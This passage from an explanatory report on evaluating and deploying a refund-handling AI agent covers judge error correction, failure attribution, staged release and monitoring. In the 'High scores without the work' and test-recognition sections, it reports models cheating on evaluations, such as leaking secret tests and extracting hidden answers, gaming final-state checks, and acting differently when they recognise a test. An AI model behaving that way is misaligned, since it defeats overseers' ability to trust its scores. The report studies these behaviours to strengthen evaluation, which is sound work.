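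Another option is to audit the judge. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 42 models over 9,218 runs, some of which an LLM judge scored. Simple rules flagged suspicious positive scores, such as credit for an empty output or a missing file. A judge from a different model family then read the full record and decided whether the evidence supported the score. The second judge overturned 143 scores. In 86 of these, the agent was stuck in a loop, and in another 20, the first judge had given credit for what the researchers call pseudo-tool calls.

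The audit covered only positive scores that the rules had flagged, so the 143 errors it found are not an estimate of the judge's total errors. It also never restored credit to runs that the first judge had wrongly failed. A team that audits only positive scores will push its overall scores down.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

If a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the overall success rate. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. The judge will report a success rate of

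r = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose s is 95% and f is 20%. If an agent succeeds in 60% of runs, the judge correctly accepts 57% of all runs and wrongly accepts another 8%, so the measured success rate is 65%. For an agent that succeeds in only 20% of runs, the measured rate is 35%. The judge's errors add 15 points to the weaker agent's score but only 5 to the better one's, so a real gap of 40 points shrinks to 30. A perfect agent would score only 95%, so the airline could not use this judge's uncorrected score to show 99% reliability.

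Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

A reported 65% becomes (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 60%, and a reported 35% becomes 20%.

Precision can't replace s and f in this calculation because it also depends on the agent's true success rate. When that rate is 60%, 57 of every 65 runs this judge accepts are real successes, a precision of 88%. When it is 20%, the same judge's precision falls to 54%. Low precision may therefore only mean that the judge graded agents that rarely succeed.

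*CXBench* provides real error rates. An expert reviewed 120 runs by GPT-5.4 mini and found that 27 had followed the process and 93 had not. The judge accepted 23 of the 27 and 10 of the 93, so s is about 85% and f about 11%. In the main experiment, the larger GPT-5.4 passed the process checks in 21.67% of its runs. If the judge made mistakes at the same rates in that experiment, the corrected figure would be about 15%.

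That correction is very rough. With only 93 failed runs, f could plausibly be from 6% to 19%, and that range alone puts the corrected figure between about 4% and 20%. The reported score also included coded rules, which would catch some of the judge's mistakes. Yu and colleagues used the same 120 runs to improve the judge, so its accuracy on new runs may be lower. They also replaced the judge with GPT-6 Astra and found that the overall verdicts agreed 92% of the time, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

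The formula also assumes that s and f stay the same when the agent changes. Suppose a new version of the refund agent succeeds just as often but writes more confident messages, and f rises from 20% to 30%. The reported score rises from 65% to 69%, although no customer is better off. Advani's results make this a realistic worry, so a team should remeasure the judge's error rates for each major version.

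The airline can avoid this assumption by having an expert read a sample from the current batch of runs. Say the judge accepts 65% of a large batch. The expert reads 100 accepted runs and finds 88 real successes, then reads 100 rejected runs and finds 9 (illustrative numbers). The estimated success rate is

0.65 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.09 ≈ 60%

with a margin of about 5 percentage points. If the expert had read 200 random runs and the airline had not used a judge at all, the margin would have been about 7 points. The judge helps, but less than one might hope, and the expert still has to read the runs.

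### High scores without the work

The grader's mistakes so far have been accidents, but an agent can also cause them by getting a good score without doing the task, as the coding agent did when its database stopped storing data. If the refund agent can write directly to the payments table, it can add a row recording a 360-euro refund and send no money. A final-state check that reads only that table will pass the run.

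Training can make this more common. If a team trains an agent on the runs its judge accepts, and 30% of those runs actually failed, the agent learns from the failures too. Lù and colleagues give this as a reason for wanting judges with higher precision. Trying many prompts and keeping the one with the best score has the same effect, but more slowly. In both cases the team is partly selecting for the judge's mistakes, so any earlier estimate of f is likely to be too low.

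In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much the path to a result can matter. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

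The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. When cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard method, the estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded those runs, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). When cheating counted as success, it was over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

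Each way of counting a cheating run has a problem. Counting it as a failure is right for measuring whether the agent did the work, but the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as a success mixes the ability to do the task with the ability to break the test. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. An airline should count them as failures, because a customer whose refund exists only in a table has not received any money.

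METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in another setting. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

All three figures depend on METR finding the cheating, which a score alone would not reveal. Reviewers mostly read failed runs when looking for wrong answer keys, but they have to read successful runs to find cheating. If an agent cheated in 1% of its successful runs, a reviewer who reads 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. It also makes sense to read the most surprising successes, such as a hard case that the agent finished in two steps. Graders should also take their evidence from records that the agent can't edit, such as the payment provider's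 log for a refund.

### When an agent recognises the test

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. It might check every customer's identity in a simulation but skip the check with real customers, so the test would overstate its reliability. It might also look for a way to exploit the test's scorer, which doesn't exist in real use. Repeating the test doesn't remove either effect, because each repetition contains the same clues that it is a test.

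METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", but METR doesn't estimate how much this changed the model's results. Agents can also mistake real systems for part of an exercise, as the Claude models did with real companies' systems.

The airline can make its simulated cases look more like real ones, for example by replacing customer names like "Test User" and booking references like "ABC123". It can also apply the same trajectory rules to a sample of live refunds and compare the violation rates. A higher rate in live use would show that the tests had understated the violation rate, but it wouldn't prove that the agent had recognised the tests, since real customers may be harder to deal with.

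METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly easy to see, which it considered somewhat reassuring. But if a later model misbehaves much less often in tests, it may really be better behaved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that testing before release can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

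## Finding the step that caused a failure

Grading can show the airline that a refund went wrong, but not what to change. When the email classifier mislabels a message, an engineer has only one input, one model and one output to examine. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure. But an agent can fail without an error message, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out, and a bad decision early in a run may have no visible effect until many steps later.

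Failure attribution means finding the component and the step that caused a failure. Suppose the refund agent pays 420 euros when it should have deducted the fee and paid 360. The payment service accepts the request, and nothing reports an error. The model may have ignored the fee, the fare tool may have returned an old rule, the prompt may have described the payment tool badly, or the agent may have relied on an outdated note in its memory. Some failures occur only when two faults combine, such as a vague request and a tool that returns a default result for vague requests.

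### What the record must contain

The agent's messages often aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) examined the 184 failures in Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably find the cause from a log that contained only the agents' outputs. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, adds the inputs each agent received and the context in which it ran. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), these fuller records improved attribution by up to 76.5%, though the typical gain was smaller.

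The refund agent's record should hold the exact text the model received at each step, including tool descriptions and any notes from memory. It should also hold each tool call with its arguments, the tool's full reply, and the versions of the model, the harness and the fare rules. If the fare tool's reply included the fee, the model failed to use it. If the reply left the fee out, the engineer can check whether the agent sent the wrong query or the tool returned a wrong answer. To rerun the agent from the middle of a case, the team also needs the state of the bookings and payments at that point.

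### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task a formal definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones. Call the new run τ^(t). The mistake is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0

and if a run contains several, the researchers choose the earliest. Because they study teams of agents, each decisive error also identifies an agent, which they call "failure-responsible". (They mean this technically. Who owes the customer or the airline money is a separate question.)

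The definition is not fully exact, because it lets the later actions change "to ensure correctness". Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong booking, notices, opens the right one and then misreads the fare rules. Correcting the first mistake and every later action would make the run succeed, so a literal reading counts opening the wrong booking as the decisive error, even though it did no harm. People who apply the definition have to judge which mistakes mattered.

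Three experts labeled the step that caused each failure in Who&When. The failed runs come from 127 systems attempting questions from GAIA and from AssistantBench, another benchmark for general assistants. An algorithm built most of the systems, and the logs from those systems have at most 10 steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps. The experts spent 84 hours on the labels, were unsure about 15–30% of them, and discussed those until they agreed. They worked from the logs and did not rerun the systems with the mistakes corrected, so the labels are expert opinions about what would have happened.

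### Asking a language model to find it

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could reproduce the experts' labels using three methods. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a decisive mistake. In the third, it picked the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake, then repeated this on that half until one step remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over tests in which the model was and was not given the right answer to the original question.

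| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 52.7 | 13.0 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 7.9 |
| Binary search | 37.1 | 20.3 | 44.0 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log was clearly the best way to identify the agent responsible, but on short logs it identified the step less accurately than guessing did. The researchers suggest that the model needs the whole log to compare agents but has trouble finding one detail in a long text. The best method found the right step in only about one in thirteen long logs.

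A near miss might still help a developer. On the long logs, reading everything at once came within five steps of the experts' answer 43% of the time, though this is a loose test because that eleven-step window covers more than a third of a typical long log. The methods did better when their answers were totaled across logs. All three correctly identified the agent in Magentic-One that made the largest number of decisive errors, which may be enough for a team to know where to start.

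### Newer models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested current models on Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 50.8% of the short logs and 35.7% of the long ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% and 35.7%. These figures are far above GPT-4o's, but the comparison is loose because the percentages fit a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of the original collection, and the paper gives no random baseline. With 10 correct out of 28, the true rate on long logs could be from about 20% to 55%. Even 20% would be well above 8%, so the models have probably improved, but they still miss the labelled step in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

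The paper's main experiment suggests that some models hold more information about the faulty step than appears in their answers. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the internal activations of small open-weight models. For Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. Unlike the prompted model, the probe was trained on labelled examples, so some of the gain may come from learning where the experts tend to place their labels.

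*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agents in the failed system investigate the failure themselves. Each agent reviews its own part in the run, questions the others and votes privately on which component was at fault. On 121 short Who&When logs, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the model, the vote was right in 57.9% of cases, compared with 30.6% for a single evaluator using the same model. These figures can't be compared with the step results from Zheng and colleagues because POIROT doesn't identify the step that caused the failure.

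The size of POIROT's advantage is also doubtful. The researchers fixed the number of culprits at one when they counted the votes, but the single evaluator could apparently name several components or none, and either answer counted as a mistake. This could help explain why the single evaluator did so much worse than GPT-4o, which identified the responsible agent in 51% of short logs under similar conditions in 2025.

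One experiment switched off parts of the procedure in a twelve-agent trading system. When the agents read each other's reports before voting, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for two of the three models. Most reports mentioned a conspicuous but harmless error in a data feed, and the agents converged on blaming the analyst who used it. A team that asks several people or models to diagnose a failure should probably collect their answers before letting them see each other's.

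All these scores depend on labels, and a method can sometimes predict a label without identifying what went wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives an example from ALFAgent, a setting with planted errors. Choosing the last step with written reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time, because the steps after a planted error had none. A team can avoid relying on labels by correcting the suspected step and rerunning the agent.

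### Replaying a failed refund

Suppose that in the run where the refund agent paid 420 euros, it requested a short summary of the booking at step 2, and the summary left out the purchase date. At step 3, the agent requested the fare rules without giving a date, and the fare tool returned last year's rules, which had no cancellation fee.

The team restores the test environment to its state just before one of these steps, replaces the agent's action or the tool's reply, and lets the same agent finish the case. Because the agent's choices vary, the team repeats this ten times for each correction. It also replays the original step unchanged ten times to see how often the agent recovers by itself. The results below are illustrative and assume that the unchanged runs fail equally often from either step.

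| Correction | Successful reruns | Gain over no correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 | – |
| Full booking record at step 2 | 8 of 10 | 70 points |
| Current fare rules at step 3 | 7 of 10 | 60 points |

Either correction is usually enough, because an agent with the full record has the date and requests the right rules, while an agent given the right rules no longer needs the date. The failure required both faults, so it has no single cause. Choosing the earliest error would identify step 2 as the cause, but that rule is only a convention. The difference between 8 and 7 successes doesn't show that one fault mattered more, since it could easily be chance.

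*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such interactions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each part's contribution over the different orders of adding the parts. Suppose making both corrections gives 9 successes out of 10. The booking correction adds 7 successes if it is made first and 2 if it is made second, an average of 4.5. The fare-rule correction adds 6 if first and 1 if second, an average of 3.5. Together, these averages account for all 8 extra successes. The paper tested the method only on synthetic examples with known answers.

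Shapley values divide the credit but don't determine what the airline should fix. The airline might well choose the fare tool, even though that correction scored lower, because a tool that rejects requests without a date would protect every refund. Changing the payment at step 5 from 420 to 360 euros would probably also repair this run every time, but it would reveal almost nothing about why the agent got the amount wrong.

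### Replay as a test of diagnoses

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this procedure to compare 13 models as diagnosticians. They collected 62 failures from a simulated online retailer whose agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. Each model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers scored it by

(success rate with the replacement) − (success rate with the original action)

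using five reruns for each. The subtraction matters. When they replayed a randomly chosen step with no correction at all, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, and a simpler test would have credited those successes to the diagnosis.

The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), but no model was significantly better than any other after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were too hard for all 13 models.

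In one run, the agent handled a customer's late-delivery refunds but left required information out of its email to her. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in 5 of 5 reruns, against 1 of 5 with the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it succeeded in 3 of 5 reruns, against 0 of 5 without that change. Five reruns are too few to be sure the earlier correction helped, but the wider results also suggest that failures can have more than one repair. Diagnoses that chose the step most other models chose raised success by 48 points on average, and those that chose a different step still raised it by about 31.

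Canale and Soulis say that their score measures whether an intervention works, which need not identify the earliest cause. They studied only failures that recurred in fresh attempts and rarely went away on a restart. An airline would also have failures that happen once in fifty runs, which are harder to study because a rerun usually succeeds without any change.

### Experts face the same ambiguity

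If several corrections would have saved a run, experts who read its log should sometimes disagree about where it went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced engineers separately read 289 logs from systems like those in Who&When and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one.

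In one of the paper's examples, one analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code, so the two placed the mistake at different steps. Some of the disagreement may instead arise because some people apply stricter standards and mark more steps, or because they miss something in a long log. The study can't separate these causes from real differences of view because nobody reran the systems.

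A proposal by In and colleagues ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, and scores models by how closely they reproduce the ranking. On the longer logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and a random ranking scores 0.13. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at attribution than they are. That seems partly right, since a benchmark with one correct answer penalises a model for naming another reasonable step. But 0.44 is still well short of a perfect match, even though a ranking gives partial credit that Who&When did not.

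### When replay doesn't work

Replay requires an environment that the team can restore. Live refunds cannot be replayed, because nobody can take back a payment and ask the customer to write the same messages again. Even a test environment may not repeat exactly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tried to replay 94 runs by coding agents and reproduced 70. The others printed values that change each time, such as random tokens. The researchers dropped those runs because continuing from a different state would test a different history.

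Correcting one step may also not be enough. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench have a decisive step that replay can verify, and that the share ranges from 0% to 87.4% across benchmarks. This is possibly because an agent that doesn't understand a policy will break it again a few steps after the correction. Where few failures have a real decisive step, the labelled step is usually where the agent gave up, so a program that always names the last step appears to be very good at diagnosing failures.

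Testing every step also takes a lot of computation. The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* averaged 66 steps, so ten reruns from each step would take an average of 660 runs per failure. It makes more sense to have an engineer or a language model suggest two or three likely steps and to rerun only from those.

Some faults don't belong to any one step. If a colleague rewords the payment tool's description in a misleading way, the model sees that text throughout the run. To check whether the wording caused a failure, the team can restore the old description, keep everything else the same and rerun the whole task. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this approach on "skills", packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. They looked for tasks that an agent failed with one skill but passed with a different skill or none, and attributed 125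 failures to the instructions. In 86 of these, a skill that looked relevant led the agent to get part of the task wrong or leave it out.

But a single pair of runs is weak evidence. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time whether or not it loads a skill, it will fail with the skill and pass without it in 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of pairs. Dong and colleagues discarded 190 of their 315 candidate failures as duplicates, likely grading errors, or cases with too little evidence, and inspected the rest by hand. An airline with only a few failures to explain could run each version ten times.

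### Patterns across many failures

Once a team has diagnosed a few dozen failures, it can sort them by kind to see what to fix first. The best-known scheme is Cemri and colleagues' Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version drew on five open-source frameworks and 150 tasks, and expert annotators identified 14 kinds of failure. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection later grew to 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, with a language model assigning the labels. Those labels can contain the same kinds of mistakes that other LLM judges make.

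*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises MAST's three broad categories. System design covers agents that ignore their task or role and systems with no rule for stopping. Inter-agent misalignment covers poor coordination, such as one agent ignoring what another has told it. Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of the result.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts the share for coordination at 32.3%. Its shares for particular kinds of failure include 11.8% for disobeying the task's specification, which is a design problem, and 9.1% for incorrect verification. The paper presents these as rates among its own agents' runs, but they may be Cemri and colleagues' figures, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Either way, an airline can't assume that its own failures will divide in the same way.

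Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even when its members are capable. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from models and frameworks from 2025 or earlier, and current models may fail less often or differently. The agents in the systems they studied also shared a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that some MAST failures, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context, while other failures appear only when agents have private information or work for different people.

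The refund agent works alone, so most of the coordination category doesn't apply to it. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a closer match, a study by Bouzenia and colleagues of 120 single-agent runs. They found incoherent chains of reasoning, agents that ignored tool output and agents that kept repeating the same action. The survey also reports an analysis of about 10,000 runs in which a badly specified plan did more damage than having no plan.

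## Approving release and keeping the evidence current

After fixing the failures it can explain, the airline must decide whether the refund agent may handle real customers' money. For the email classifier, the team would compare the error rate with a limit it had chosen, and a clerk would still act on each label. For the refund agent, the airline must also decide how much the agent may do without a clerk. The airline must decide again when the agent or its surroundings change, because test results apply only to the system the team tested.

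### Average success and serious harm

The airline can base its threshold for average success on how well its clerks do the job now. Suppose clerks get 97% of refunds right. In a test on 600 varied cases, the agent gets 588 right, or 98%. (These numbers are illustrative, like all the refund figures below.) Allowing for sampling error, the agent's true success rate is probably between 96.5% and 98.9%. The airline can't claim that the agent is as good as its clerks until the lower end of that range is above 97%.

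An average score can hide an increase in serious harm. Suppose a new version raises success from 96% to 98% but pays impostors twice as often. In 10,000 refunds, 200 more customers get the right result, so a combined score would probably rise even though fraud has doubled. The airline therefore needs a maximum rate for each serious harm that applies however much average success improves. It can't set that maximum at zero, because no number of tests can confirm a rate of zero, and human clerks sometimes pay impostors too.

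A tolerable rate depends on what the agent has permission to do. If it makes N payments a year, none larger than L, and a share q of them are wrongful, the airline should expect to lose at most

N × q × L

a year. With 100,000 payments, one wrongful payment in 1,000 and a limit of 500 euros, that is 50,000 euros. With a limit of 50 euros, it is 5,000. A low limit can make up for thin evidence, but only where the harm is a loss of money. An agent that may pay no more than ten euros can still reveal a customer's travel plans to a stranger.

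The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, takes a similar view in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean what they previously called artificial intelligence. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC links the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure or misuse. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

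### From proposals to payments

The airline can widen the agent's authority in stages and collect evidence at each one. The success rates below are lower bounds of confidence intervals.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Look up bookings and draft refunds, which a clerk checks and pays | 90% success in simulation; no refund proposed in 300 varied impostor cases | Any personal details revealed to a stranger |
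| Small refunds | Pay up to 50 euros and propose the rest | 97% success on real proposals; no payment in 3,000 varied impostor cases; a payment service that enforces the limit | Any payment before an identity check, or 5 errors in a weekly sample of 100 |
| Wider authority | Pay up to 500 euros and propose the rest | 97% success on proposals between 50 and 500 euros; 10,000 small refunds with no payment before an identity check | The same, or any double payment |

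The agent pays small refunds itself but still only proposes larger ones. Success on small refunds is weak evidence that it would handle a 400-euro refund correctly, because small refunds may involve simpler fares. The proposals let the airline test the agent directly on larger refunds.

It should be easier to move the agent back a stage than to promote it. A named manager might approve each promotion after reading the evidence, but any clerk on duty should be able to withdraw the agent's permission to pay. The airline has to decide beforehand what happens to half-finished refunds, and it has to keep enough trained clerks to take over, because the last column of the table is useless without them.

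The OCC makes related suggestions for banks, as Mayer Brown explains. A bank may describe an agent's permitted actions in testable terms, and a use approved for internal research may need another review before it reaches customers. In the OCC's view, activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. The refund run that skipped the identity check could count as a failure by that standard.

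### Errors that a trial misses

Suppose the airline runs a trial in which the agent issues small refunds to 1,000 customers, and the agent's true rate of serious errors is 1 in 1,000 refunds. The trial has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no serious errors. If the airline then released the agent to handle 100,000 refunds a year, the agent would make about 100 serious errors a year. By the rule of three, a trial with no serious errors shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

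A longer trial would reduce that problem, but some errors can't happen during a trial. In the proposals stage, the agent never calls the payment service, so it can't pay twice after a timeout. Thieves have little reason to probe an agent that can't pay them. A trial in May won't include a winter storm that cancels hundreds of flights and brings in thousands of claims under rules that clerks rarely use. Customers also need time to learn that mentioning a bereavement gets their claim sent to a human.

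The team has to test these situations in simulation and keep those tests even if a live trial goes well. Each promotion also makes certain mistakes possible in live use for the first time, so the airline should read more of the agent's trajectories in the weeks after a promotion than in the weeks before.

### How teams release agents in practice

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how teams build and check agents that already have users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and 6 with pilots. Their 47-question online survey received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip any question, so the main figures come from smaller groups.

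| Finding | Share | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

Of the agents, 47% ran fewer than five steps before a person intervened. Short runs limit how far errors can accumulate. At 99% accuracy per step, all 10 steps of a 10-step run succeed about 90% of the time. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also had their agents follow a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance.

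It is safer to read the 74% as the share of teams that use any human evaluation, although the paper describes these teams as depending "primarily" on it. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% chose LLM judges and 42% chose coded rules. With only 31 responses, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86% from sampling error alone.

Teams without a benchmark relied on user feedback, live monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. In regulated fields, experts needed months to collect and label data for a benchmark. One supplier gave each client different tools and dialogue, so no single benchmark suited them all. A team with an AI agent for insurance learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. The airline's threshold based on its clerks' success rate would also be unusual, because only 39% of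 surveyed teams compared their agent with existing software or people, and 26% said they had no meaningful baseline.

Many teams made up for limited testing by restricting what the agent could do. One agent that investigated outages could read the production system but only wrote reports for engineers. Other agents worked in an isolated copy, where coded checks had to pass before any change reached the real system. Interviewed teams often released an agent to their own staff first, because mistakes there had less serious consequences and experts could step in. These restrictions closely resemble the airline's proposals stage.

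Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as "fixed prevalence estimates". The survey probably overrepresents people in the researchers' professional networks, most of the teams interviewed are in the Americas, and the field is changing quickly. GPT-5 came out during the study, and agents' time horizons have grown several-fold since then, so teams may have relaxed their step limits.

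The study is also weak evidence that short runs and human checks make agents reliable. It included only agents that had reached users, with no comparison group of abandoned projects, and it relied on teams' own reports of reliability without auditing the systems. Teams might limit steps because their agents are unreliable, and the limits might not help enough. The interviews are still useful for the reasons teams gave and the variety of restrictions they tried.

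### What a reviewer catches

Suppose 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong and the clerk catches 80% of those. The share of refunds that go out wrong is then

0.02 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.004

or 4 in 1,000. The formula makes human review look like a dependable filter, but the 80% is an average over errors that differ greatly in how easy they are to see.

A clerk who sees the fare, the fee and the proposed amount can catch a subtraction error, but can't tell that an identity check was skipped if the screen doesn't show its result. If the clerk and the agent both rely on an outdated fare page, the clerk will approve the wrong amount. Reviewing more carefully wouldn't help in either case, but showing the clerk the identity service's own record and the date of the fare rules would.

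The agent's wording can mislead a reviewer, as it misled the LLM judges in Advani's study. That study didn't include clerks, but a clerk who reads only the agent's summary has less evidence than those judges had. Even experts with the full record sometimes disagree, as they did in *AgentRewardBench*.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the agent improves. In experiments, people searching images for targets, such as weapons in baggage scans, tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. If the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, a clerk who used to see an error in every 50 proposals now sees one in every 500. If the clerk's catch rate also fell from 80% to 50%, wrong refunds would fall only fourfold, from 4 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, although the agent's errors fell tenfold.

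Workload can also weaken review. If a clerk takes ten minutes to handle a refund and three to review an agent's proposal, 500 refunds a day take 83 hours without the agent and 25 hours with it. A manager who wants to save more time can ask for reviews in one minute, and the approval log will look the same. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) warns that, legally, merely naming a reviewer may not amount to meaningful oversight. Reviewers need enough information, the authority to intervene and a practical chance to do so.

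The airline can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. A tester mixes 100 wrong proposals into the clerks' normal work and blocks their payment. If the clerks catch 80, their true catch rate for errors of this kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The test should include missing identity checks and outdated rules as well as bad arithmetic, and report each type separately. On another sample, clerks could work out the refund before seeing the agent's proposal, because the agent's number may influence theirs.

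Reviewing every case gets expensive as volume grows, so teams choose which ones people see. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had an LLM judge score its confidence in each response, then sent experts the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Teams need the random sample to learn how often the judge is wrong when its confidence is high. Relying on the agent's own confidence would be riskier, because it predicted errors poorly on τ-bench.

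### Why test results expire

An airline that did all this in spring could have an untested agent by autumn, even if it wrote no new code. The provider may update the model, a colleague may reword a tool description, and the airline may open a route to a country whose customers write in another language. The agent's memory also keeps growing. Each change weakens a different part of the evidence, so each needs different tests.

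| Change | Main worry | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any behaviour may differ | All cases, with repeated runs and impostor tests, and the LLM judge's error rates |
| New tool or tool description | The agent picks the wrong tool or amount | Recorded cases, then simulated cases that use the tool, including its faults |
| New fare rules | The answer key and the agent's notes are out of date | Correct both, then test the refund calculator and the affected fares |
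| Growing memory | Old notes change decisions | The same cases with a copy of the live memory and with an empty one |
| New group of customers | Requests differ from the test cases | New cases from that group, then proposals only |
| Higher payment limit | The same mistake costs more | A new release decision, with faults and impostors at the new amounts |

After a narrow change, some old evidence may still apply. For example, a new fee on flexible fares shouldn't affect identity checks, as long as the fare rules sit in a separate tool. If the rules are part of the prompt, the model reads them at every step, so the team has less reason to assume that the rest of the model's behaviour is unchanged.

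A new model version is harder to handle. Suppose the old model passed 3,000 impostor tests and the new one passes a quick check of 300. The airline now knows only that the new model fails in fewer than about 1 in 100 such cases, because the 3,000 earlier results describe a different model. A short retest can reveal that an update has broken something badly, but it can't show that harmful failures are still as rare as before. Until the team has repeated the long test, it can limit the new version to proposing actions or keep using the old one.

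Some of the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* had shaped their prompts, harnesses and tests around one model's behaviour, so a newer model could break the agent's workflow. One team therefore ran older models alongside newer ones. Teams also avoided training models further on their own data, partly because they would have to repeat the training after each upgrade.

### Pinning and monitoring

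Version pinning means requesting one particular version of a model instead of whichever is latest. It lets the team compare an update with the current version on the same cases before customers use it. But providers eventually withdraw old versions, so pinning only postpones the retest. Pinning also applies only to the model, so the tools, memory and customers can still change.

Pinning may not be available to a company that buys a finished agent. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* in the National Law Review (2026) points out that a supplier may modify the underlying model or introduce new agents while the bank's contract stays the same. A buyer can ask for a contract that requires notice of such changes early enough to retest before they take effect.

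Monitoring can detect unannounced changes. A program can check every live refund against rules such as identity before payment, while an expert checks a random sample for mistakes that take judgement to spot. Suppose the expert reviews 100 refunds a week, and five or more errors send the agent back to proposals, as in the release table. If the success rate drops from 98% to 92%, the first weekly sample has about a 91% chance of triggering that rule. If nothing changes, about one week in twenty gives a false alarm. The airline could require more errors before acting, which would reduce false alarms but slow its response to real drops.

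The same sample is nearly useless for detecting rare harm. If 1 refund in 1,000 has a serious error, a week's sample will contain no such errors about 90% of the time. Complaints reveal only some of them, because a customer may report a refund that is 60 euros too low but probably won't report one that is 60 euros too high. Conventional outage alarms don't help, because an agent can stay operational while taking unauthorised actions. Steptoe notes that the OCC's framework covers this case.

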